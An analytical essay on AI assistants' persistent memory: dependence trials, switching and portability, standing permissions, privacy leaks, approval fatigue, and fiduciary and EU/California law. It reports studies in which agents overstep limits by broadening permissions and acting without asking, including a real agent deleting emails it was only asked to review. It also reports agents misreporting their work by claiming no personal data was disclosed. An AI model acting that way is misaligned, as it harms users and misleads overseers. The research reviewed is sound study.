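| Outcome | Difference with memory | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | No |
| Finding it friendly, kind and pleasant | −0.06 | No |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | −0.09 | No |
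| Regret about what one shared or decided | 0.08 | No |
| Accepting its impossible suggestions | 0.05 | No |
| Accepting its plausible suggestions | 0.17 | Yes |
| Personal details disclosed in the chats | 0.25 | Just short |
| Taking its advice, after the first session | −0.35 | Yes |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23 | Yes |

People noticed the memory and rated the chatbot as much more personalised, but they didn't like it more or feel closer to it. Closeness grew over the five days at about the same rate in every group. The main results include no direct measure of trust, but ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, the closest measures, also rose about equally.

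The significant results point in different directions, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. The suggestions were new uses for a household object, which the chatbot proposed in a task after the last session, so accepting a plausible one isn't a mistake.

The reluctance to take advice after the first session is odd, because the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. They also note that the chatbot already had instructions to personalise its answers. Those instructions seem the likelier explanation for the memory group.

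The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. This result deserves a follow-up, because if it holds up, memory leads people to share more for an assistant to remember without noticing that they are doing so.

The trial is limited as evidence about dependence because the researchers paid people to attend and chose the topics, so nobody could show dependence by coming back unprompted or by struggling to stop. They also designed it to detect differences of 0.3 or more, so it could have missed smaller effects, which could add up over a year.

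*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a longer trial that also varied memory. Of the 3,532 British adults who took part, 2,026 signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to it in a single session. The researchers adjusted the model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the more relationship-seeking end, it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

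Memory had no significant effect on most outcomes, including how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot. It did shift people's view of the chatbot from tool toward friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale.

Whether the chatbot was warm or cold mattered more. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. People also became sadder at the end of each week's conversations, especially if they had a warm version. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern psychologists associate with addiction.

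In the study, 23.4% of people were classified as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. But people were sorted only by whether each trend rose or fell, so about a quarter would land in that group even if both trends were random. The growth in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 20 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The trial gives some reason to worry about emotional dependence, but warmth seems to contribute more to it than memory does. People thought the warm versions remembered them better even when those versions had no memory.

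Both trials used summaries of short chats. Neither can show what happens when an assistant has a year of someone's life to draw on.

### Trials that did not vary memory

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

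In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that using voice was associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because voice led people to talk for longer. In a revised version, they found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

In the trial, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be because heavy use harms people, because people who are struggling use it more, or both. The trial can't show which, because participants decided for themselves how much to use it beyond the daily minimum.

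*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either the companion app Replika or, for comparison, word games, for 21 days. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

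Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants four weeks later whether they had kept using the chatbot. A trial of memory should do the same, because what people do once they are no longer paid is better evidence of dependence than how they feel about a chatbot during a study.

Outside trials, signs of strong reliance are common among people who use companion apps. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 adults. They found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm in only 10.5%. They define overreliance as reliance that grows more intense or compulsive, crowds out other people, or reduces someone's autonomy, and they don't treat attachment as a problem in itself.

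### The cost of leaving

Memory's part in lock-in is easier to see. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a user who switches has to teach a new assistant her preferences, and that leaving is also psychologically harder if the old one knows her coping routines and relationship troubles. Anthropic uses the practical part of this argument to attract customers. Its *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells them, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work", and offers to import what matters in under a minute.

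Lock-in may still be more of a future risk than a current problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, there is no significant lock-in yet, but switching is likely to become less appealing as personalisation improves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic introduced its import tool when users were already looking to leave ChatGPT, after OpenAI was criticised for a military deal.

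Staying with one assistant doesn't prove lock-in, because people may think it is the best. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations by looking at which tasks people take to more than one assistant, rather than which assistants they have tried.

A user can move her saved memories to Claude or Gemini by copying a prompt from the new assistant into her old one, which then lists what it remembers about her. She pastes that list into the new assistant. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) promises that Gemini will then understand "the same key facts" she has shared with other apps. Gemini can also import her old chats.

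The copy may be far from complete, because it contains only what the old assistant lists. When Jarin and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT and Claude for what they remembered, both left out more than half. The import prompt is much more thorough and asks the assistant to confirm that it has left nothing out, but the user has no easy way to check. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* also notes that ChatGPT's data export doesn't include memory as a clean file, so she can't rely on that instead.

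The new assistant may not keep everything it receives. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. A user's job and writing style should transfer reasonably well, but the coping routines that made leaving hard might not.

The list may also carry old mistakes to the new assistant because nobody wrote it, a point Gaertner makes about the memory log in Google's demonstration. But the woman would see the list before pasting it, and might notice for the first time that it described her as avoiding public speaking.

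European law helps less than one might expect. The GDPR gives people a right to move their data, including directly from one company to another where feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) observes that direct transfers haven't happened much. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import tool isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

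The law's idea of portable data also fits background synthesis poorly. Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) distinguishes what users put into an AI system from "derived data", which the company produces by processing that input, and would exclude derived data from portability. An assistant's inferences about a user look like derived data, and they may account for much of its usefulness to her. A rival assistant could draw similar inferences from her old chats, so she wouldn't have to start from nothing. But *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists poor usability, incompatible systems and mistrust between services among the remaining barriers.

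Import tools therefore reduce the practical difficulty of switching but do little about emotional attachment. They don't help someone who wants to stop being remembered by any assistant.

### When use changes what people want

Even if a user could leave without losing anything, she might stay because the assistant had changed what she wants. When she first gave permission, she didn't know what living with the assistant would be like. If she gives it again a year later, the practice she is approving will have helped shape her judgement of it. A critic could conclude that neither permission does much to legitimize the practice.

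There is some evidence that such changes happen quickly. After five days, participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues thought it more acceptable to share intimate information with chatbots and to seek care and friendship from them. The memory group and the group without personalisation also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were more interested in AI companionship after a month with a warm chatbot than after a month with a cold one, but a single session made no such difference.

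However, people often validly choose things that change them. Someone who takes up the piano can't know how much she will come to love it, and marriage changes what people want in ways they can't list in advance. Kirk and colleagues themselves point out that excitement fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. If changed preferences cancelled consent, hardly any friendship or career would be legitimate.

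I'd put the difference in how the change comes about and what the person gets from it.

A piano teacher who discovered that flattery kept pupils paying after they had stopped learning would bear some blame, even if every pupil wanted to continue. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, yet they grew sadder about parting from it. A month of warmth from the chatbot did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

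That counts against designing assistants so that users will miss them. It is an argument against memory only if a provider uses stored information to make leaving harder, which neither trial tested.

Memory can also hold people to preferences they have given up. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that contest or redirect a user's current requests because of what they remember about her. When an assistant openly resisted, people completed fewer tasks, but the messages they did send followed their instructions. When it quietly substituted something else, people finished the task, but the result was less faithful to what they had asked for.

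Suppose the woman gets over her panic attacks and asks her assistant to write an enthusiastic acceptance of a speaking invitation. If it still relies on last year's picture of her, it might write a hesitant one. She needs to be able to withdraw that picture as well as her permission, and she may not realise the assistant is still using it.

### Reliance a user would endorse

One way to tell good reliance from bad is to ask whether the user would endorse it on reflection, knowing how it developed and what she gives up for it. Akbulut and colleagues propose a similar test for sharing personal information, and say that users who can't endorse what they shared should be able to find and remove it easily.

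The test gets many cases right. Several of the disabled people interviewed by Taheri and colleagues were glad not to have to explain their needs again. They might find it hard to give up the assistant's memory, but only because it helps them. Their position differs from that of someone who can no longer answer an email without consulting the assistant and wishes she could.

The test is harder to apply from outside. A provider can see that someone uses its assistant every day, but if people can want something without liking it, daily use is weak evidence of endorsement. The test may also be too strict. Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans consider themselves addicted to their phones, yet few people would say that phone makers wrong all of them. And the assistant has already influenced the user who does the reflecting.

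A trial period without memory would help with this last problem. A user could pause Claude's memory for two weeks and then decide whether to keep it, having tried both. A reset would be a poor way to experiment because it can't be undone, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work*.

Missing the memory wouldn't prove that she was dependent in a troubling way, but what she missed would help her judge whether she was. She would probably approve of relying on it to avoid retyping her diet, but she might feel differently if she had been unable to choose a watch without it. This leaves the judgement to her, as defenders of awareness and controls want, but it works only if going without the memory is easy enough for her to try.

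### Minors and people in distress

The trials by Kirk et al. and Akbulut et al. recruited only adults, so they offer no direct evidence about children. But Nguyen et al. cite surveys in which 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 10% of adults. They also describe a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. She alleges that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from offline activities. The allegation doesn't show that memory played a part.

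Awareness and controls do less to legitimize persistent memory for children than for adults. A 14-year-old can say whether she likes being remembered, but she is still working out what she values, and nobody can ask the adult she will become whether she agrees. OpenAI lets parents manage some memory controls on linked teenage accounts, but a parent's choice is not the teenager's own, and a teenager who has confided about trouble at home may have good reason not to want a parent involved.

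Adults in distress can usually reflect, though perhaps not at the time. Someone who writes to an assistant during a panic attack could decide a week later, if asked, whether it should keep what she wrote.

That reflection may be less reliable when people are lonely. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards. They didn't respond more strongly than others to the combination of warm chatbots and emotional topics, so making the chatbot colder might not be enough to protect them.

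Denying memory to everyone in distress would also be a mistake, since they may benefit most from not having to repeat a painful story. The evidence for that benefit is still limited. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 60 stressed adults a chatbot that remembered either past conversations alone or past conversations and data from a wearable ring. Stress fell by 3.6% in the first group and 14.2% in the second, but the difference wasn't significant. The study wasn't randomised, and it had no group without memory.

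Taking memory away can also cause harm. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A provider that worries about a user's attachment should therefore be reluctant to erase the assistant's memory without warning, even if it believes the user would be better off without it.

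## Assistants that act on what they remember

A user can ignore an assistant's bad advice, but she can't always undo its actions, such as sending a message or paying a bill.

The woman in the running example never saw the reply that mentioned her panic attacks before the assistant sent it to the conference organiser.

### How a remark becomes a standing permission

A standing permission is an authorization that a user gives once and an assistant treats as covering later actions. Suppose a user gave one in May, when a colleague invited her to lunch on a day she was away. The assistant drafted a refusal and asked whether to send it. She replied, "Yes, and you don't need to check these with me." At that point, she knew she was permitting short notes to colleagues about lunch.

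The assistant then saved a note, perhaps "Send replies to invitations without asking," which leaves out both the colleague and the lunch. She may have seen a message that its memory had changed, but she had little reason to check the wording.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools) often broaden permissions in this way. They gave agents 20 trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Across five Claude models, 69 to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule, and an AI judge rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction.

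The agents then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, each containing a reason to check with the user first. In one, a batch of disability decisions wrongly marked a blind man's status as unconfirmed, because the request for evidence had reached him in a format he couldn't read. The table shows how often agents acted without asking in the everyday, non-coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | With the original conversation | With its own note |
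|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the failure, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Fable 5, the strongest model they tested, mostly avoided it. But all the agents had instructions to check with the user when warranted, and a note about chores often overrode those instructions.

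Reading the notes wouldn't reliably warn a user either. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. If the woman had opened her memory list and found a narrow note about lunch invitations, she still couldn't have told how broadly the assistant would apply it.

### When circumstances change

By autumn she was looking for a new job, and the conference organiser worked for a company she hoped to join. She knew her replies to invitations now mattered more, but she had forgotten her remark about lunch, so she didn't think to withdraw it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and usually has no way to detect this. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with an agent's authority.

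Withdrawing a permission may not work if the assistant records the change badly. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested this in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, using workplace histories in which permissions changed over time. In one history, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a manager later limits this to lunches. A supplier record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The AI system keeping the notes mistakes that listing for a permission, and a second AI system orders the refreshments.

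When a model updated structured notes after each batch of events without rereading earlier batches, agents carried out 28% of unauthorized requests on average. When it wrote the notes in one go from the full history, they carried out less than 1%. Once the notes contained a false permission, agents acted on it 99% of the time. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three batches cut unauthorized actions to about 4%, but later updates could bring the errors back. The histories deliberately included misleading records, so they were harder than most people's inboxes.

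Cerruti and colleagues also cite a real case from February 2026. When an email agent condensed its working notes, it lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that she had asked it only to review.

One repair is to record that a permission has ended instead of deleting it. *HabitusMem* (2026) found that marking a preference as withdrawn helps an agent recognise later requests that rely on it, whereas deleting the preference leaves the agent with no record to check those requests against. This makes sense for "send without asking" but would be a poor way to handle the panic attacks, which she may want the assistant to forget altogether.

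### Details that reach the wrong person

When she asked the assistant to decline the conference, she knew it would write to the organiser, but she didn't know it would give a reason or that it still remembered the one it gave.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, and asked models to write to doctors, employers, landlords and others on their behalf. High blood pressure, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. A labelling model judged the details from several attitudes to privacy, and the test counted only those it found clearly necessary or clearly inappropriate.

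After one task, GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the details somewhere they didn't belong. After 40 tasks it had disclosed 9.6%, or 25.1% when the researchers ran every task five times. The 9.6% is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely send the same message five times. Each detail has to be disclosed only once to be exposed, so a user who judges an assistant safe after a week might be wrong after a year.

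The other models did worse or shared less of what was needed. Across five runs, Qwen-3 32B inappropriately disclosed 69% of the details. GPT-4o disclosed only 15%, but it included 44% of the details its messages required, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Telling models to protect privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

These models date from 2025, and they saw the person's whole memory with every task, which probably made leaks more likely than in a product that retrieves a few entries. Training can also reduce leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to judge what suits each recipient, and its disclosures on the same test were below 5% after 48 tasks, down from about 26%.

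Another option is to filter the memory. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) found in *HEAMS*, a set of tests for agent memory, that a policy restricting what an agent could recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but made its messages less helpful.

Assistants can carry preferences, as well as facts, from one setting to another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared assistants used both at work and at home, and found that memory kept a preference but lost the setting it belonged to. The woman might be happy for an assistant to explain her absences to her sister without asking, but horrified if it did the same with her employer. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, observes that other people know us in particular roles, and that a general-purpose assistant blurs the boundaries between those roles.

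### Connected services and other agents

An assistant that books a flight or searches a shop passes information to software the user never sees. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that agents sent an average of 5.9 sensitive details each time they called an outside tool, and about 3.7 of these were unnecessary. Health information appeared even in travel, workplace and financial requests.

Services can encourage assistants to overshare by asking for more than they need. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, had 17 freely downloadable models make bookings for simulated users, with access to the users' past preferences and personal details. Adding two "recommended" fields to a form raised the share of bookings in which an agent sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%. The users had also named two details they wanted the agent to ask about before sharing. Agents sent one of these without asking in 22%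 of all bookings, even though they had been given the instruction.

Several agents may also draw on the same memory. Goel and colleagues point out that the user's information is then only as safe as the least careful agent keeps it, unless the memory system controls access. Loomba and Leong add that outsiders may plant false memories, and an assistant could then act on a permission the user never gave.

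Afterwards, the user may know only what the assistant tells her. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that use a web browser, which can reveal things about a user through their clicks. For example, opening a congregation's registration page reveals her religion. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked something, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. If the woman's assistant had reported only "I've declined the invitation", she might have learned from the organiser what else it had disclosed.

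### What people do with approval requests

The assistant could ask her before acting, which is the obvious remedy, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The best measurements come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

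Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain that drop, but it doesn't explain why most testers missed the command at the start.

Part of the answer may be that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

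People do better with plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these.

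Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only 40% of the extra actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Having set rules may have made them feel safe, but the study can't show why they approved so many. It used no real money or accounts, and the second group was recruited only partly at random. People in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that an approval system works.

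An assistant can also store a user's approvals in memory. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An assistant that learned a user's preferences from these approvals would treat one she gave because she was tired as standing permission.

### Three designs for permission

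An assistant could ask the woman when it stores a detail or before it uses one. Or it could follow limits that she sets in advance for each type of action, with permissions that expire unless she renews them.

| Design | What it asks of her | What it would have done about the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Approval when a detail is stored | To foresee how the assistant might use it | Probably nothing, because she wanted help with the talk and would have agreed |
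| Approval when a detail is used | To read and judge each request | Caught the disclosure, if the request named the panic attacks and she read it |
| Limits by type of action, with expiry dates | To choose sensible rules and renew them | Stopped it, if a rule barred sending health information to other people |

When an assistant asks for approval to store a detail, the user knows least about how it will be used later. Asking then suits people who don't want the assistant to keep the detail at all, but a "yes" can't settle who else may learn it. Asking when the assistant is about to use the detail is better timed, but it works only if the assistant asks rarely. Goel and colleagues list both kinds of approval among a memory system's responsibilities, but their tests cover neither.

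Limits by type take the least day-to-day effort from her, but broad rules fit individual cases badly. A ban on sending messages would block the refusal she wanted, and "ask" just postpones the decision. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one for a particular recipient, and a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action. A countdown would help with an email only if she happened to be looking.

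Expiry dates would have dealt with the lunch remark. If permission to send replies without checking had expired after three months, the assistant would have shown her the message to the organiser before sending it. However, none of these studies tests expiry, and users could end up approving renewal requests without reading them too.

I'd combine the last two designs, with a fixed limit that makes the assistant ask the user before disclosing sensitive information or taking actions that are hard to undo. Software outside the model should enforce that limit, because the agents in Liu's study so often ignored a written instruction. The software would still need to recognise sensitive information, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes how hard it is to determine what data a task requires when it is described in ordinary language.

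This would leave some unwanted actions unchecked, such as a booking based on an old preference for early flights. That seems acceptable, because a wrong flight is usually easier to fix than a disclosure, and users are more likely to read the important questions if there are fewer questions overall. Better models may also reduce the trade-off. In Liu's study, the models that served users best tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

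### The comparison with a human assistant

Human assistants routinely act on preferences they remember. An assistant who knows that his employer likes aisle seats books one without asking, and she would find it tiresome if he checked. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to object when software does the same.

The reply is right about the aisle seat, but the employer's knowledge that her assistant remembers things is only a small part of what makes his conduct acceptable. He understands that "don't check with me" about lunch doesn't apply to a contract. He notices that she has started looking for jobs, or asks when something seems different, and he tells her what he did so that she can correct him. Liu similarly judges software agents by whether they follow the user's latest wishes, share only what the service needs, stay within their authority and report truthfully.

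Software could meet these standards, so the comparison gives no reason to forbid assistants from acting on memory. It does show what was wrong with the message to the organiser. A human assistant who disclosed his employer's panic attacks while declining an invitation would owe her an apology, even if she had known that he knew about them.

Human assistants also misjudge things and gossip, but an employer learns one person's judgement over months and gives him more freedom as he earns it. A software assistant's judgement can change overnight when the company replaces the model. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the same kind of remark led one Claude model to act without asking in 79% of everyday tasks and another in 5%. Newer models generally did better, but a user who has learned how far to trust her assistant may have to learn it again after an update.

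## Duties that apply whatever the user has agreed to

A human assistant has a duty to be discreet even if his employer never negotiated for it. The law imposes similar duties on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers, doctors and trustees who have power over someone else's affairs and must use it for her benefit. A patient keeps this protection even if she doesn't read a notice. Several legal scholars would extend these duties to companies that hold personal data. If they are right, the woman could justifiably complain about the watch or the career advice even though she knew about memory and left it on.

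### Companies as fiduciaries

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin developed the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). People have to tell lawyers and doctors sensitive things to get help, and they can't easily check what happens to that information. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position to these professionals, because they invite people's trust and know far more about users than users know about them. He would give these companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. American states can punish lawyers for revealing clients' secrets without violating the First Amendment, and Balkin thinks the same reasoning allows states to restrict what companies do with personal data.

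Balkin expects less of these companies than of doctors. They could still sell advertising and wouldn't have to warn users about every unwise choice, but they couldn't use what users had told them against those users. He was writing mainly about search engines and social networks. The comparison suits an assistant better, since the woman mentioned her panic attacks to get help.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under this duty, a company that people trust with their data must not process it, or design its products, in ways that conflict with their best interests. This can explain why the woman might object even though her information never left the conversation. The company was disloyal if the assistant used her panic attacks to sell her a more expensive watch because the maker paid a commission, but not if it suggested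 the watch because tracking stress would probably help her. Even then, the assistant should have told her the reason.

Solove attaches four duties to "murky consent", his term for consent that gives a company a weak licence to use data. One is loyalty, and the others concern how the company gets consent, what people reasonably expect, and risk.

A company would need stronger forms of consent for riskier uses. A notice might be enough for information about a vegetarian diet, while a highly risky use would need a pop-up warning and something to slow the user down. Consent would be invalid if the company used the data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect. Solove gives the example of training AI, which a company couldn't make acceptable just by adding a sentence to its privacy notice. Consent would also be invalid if the risk was unreasonable given the benefit. He points out that people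 can agree to become firefighters but not to buy tainted food.

Solove wants these duties partly because he thinks clearer consent can make companies bolder. A firm with a record of a million people clicking "accept" may feel more entitled to their data than one that knows its permission is doubtful. By that reasoning, a better consent screen for memory could leave users worse off if nothing else changed.

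The duty about expectations has a weakness, because Solove ties what is reasonable to common social norms. Once every assistant gives career advice based on old health remarks, people may come to expect it. The duty of loyalty is less vulnerable to this problem, since a practice can be familiar and still be bad for users.

### Loyalty to users and shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against this approach in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders. A company that makes its money from advertising gains when users stay longer and reveal more about themselves, so its directors would have to serve both stockholders and users, whose interests often conflict. Doctors face conflicts of interest too, but a medical practice doesn't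 depend on them in the same way.

Khan and Pozen suspect that a duty compatible with this business model would change little. If the model is the problem, they would rather lawmakers confronted it directly. They also worry that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and draw attention away from efforts to reduce their market power.

Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. A statute requiring loyalty to users would limit what directors could do for stockholders, just as safety and wage laws already do. Companies that manage other people's investments owe duties to both clients and stockholders.

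That seems to answer the legal objection, but the company still has a reason to evade the duty, and disloyal advice is hard to detect. It is therefore easier to expect loyalty from an assistant that users pay for than from one funded by advertising, although a subscription business also gains when leaving is difficult.

Delaware law is a smaller obstacle for two of the three companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI reorganised its business as one in 2025. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives users no rights of their own.

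OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes something like a promise of loyalty. It commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. This is the right promise, but it concerns the company's aims in training, which outsiders can't observe, and OpenAI can withdraw it.

### What the GDPR requires

European law already imposes several duties that apply even when the user is aware of the memory. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and must not use it in ways incompatible with them. Writing a script for a talk is a specific purpose, but a provider will probably say that its purpose was to personalise the assistant, which would cover the script, the job and the watch. In guidance from 2013, European data protection authorities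 gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague, and "personalising your assistant" may not be much more specific.

Data minimisation requires a company to limit data to what it needs for its purpose. Background synthesis fits this awkwardly, because it reads many chats in case something in them proves useful. But a vaguer purpose can seem to justify more data, so this principle is only as strict as the previous one.

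If a company relies on consent, as Google does for Gemini's Memory, users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. That standard is demanding when the feature is on by default, because users did nothing to turn it on. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of their data unlawful.

The rules on health are the strictest. The GDPR forbids companies from processing health data unless one of a few exceptions applies. For a general assistant, the obvious one is explicit consent, which a default setting can't supply. A company whose assistant records, unprompted, that a European user has panic attacks therefore needs a better justification than a help page warning that sensitive details may appear in memory. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that data can fall under these rules even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly, so companies can't assume that inferences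 are exempt.

Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and gives people a right to have it corrected. The sponge-cake inference about a gluten allergy is therefore a legal problem as well as an annoyance. California's general privacy law also gives people a right to correct their data, and it expressly counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. A company therefore can't defend a false conclusion by saying the user never typed it.

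Regulators have applied the general rules to a companion app with persistent memory. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million after finding that it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. Although the case was not specifically about memory, it shows that users' enthusiasm for a companion app does not exempt the company from these rules.

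### Manipulation and companion chatbots

The EU AI Act bans some manipulation whatever the user has agreed to. Since February 2025, companies may not use AI with purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

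The requirement of significant harm leaves out most of what could happen to the woman. Severe panic attacks might count as a disability, but one overpriced watch is unlikely to count as significant harm. An assistant that repeatedly steered someone in debt towards expensive loans would be much more likely to meet the requirement.

The Act's disclosure rule, in force since August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to mention memory or disclose the system's objectives. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a label did not reduce persuasion.

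California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. These are systems that respond like a human, can meet someone's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. An assistant with memory is more likely to fit this description, but the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It is debatable whether the law covers a general assistant that someone uses for both spreadsheets and companionship.

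Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also have a published protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

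SB 243 doesn't limit what a chatbot remembers or how it uses the information. Legislators removed an earlier draft's restriction on unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, which was closer to a rule against encouraging dependence. Its crisis protocol is still a useful precedent because it protects even users who have never opened a settings page.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

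OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, deals with memory in more detail than any of these laws. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth since May 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

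KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, summarises a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on using context, including memories and past chats. Under this section, a model shouldn't use or mention something "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. It shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

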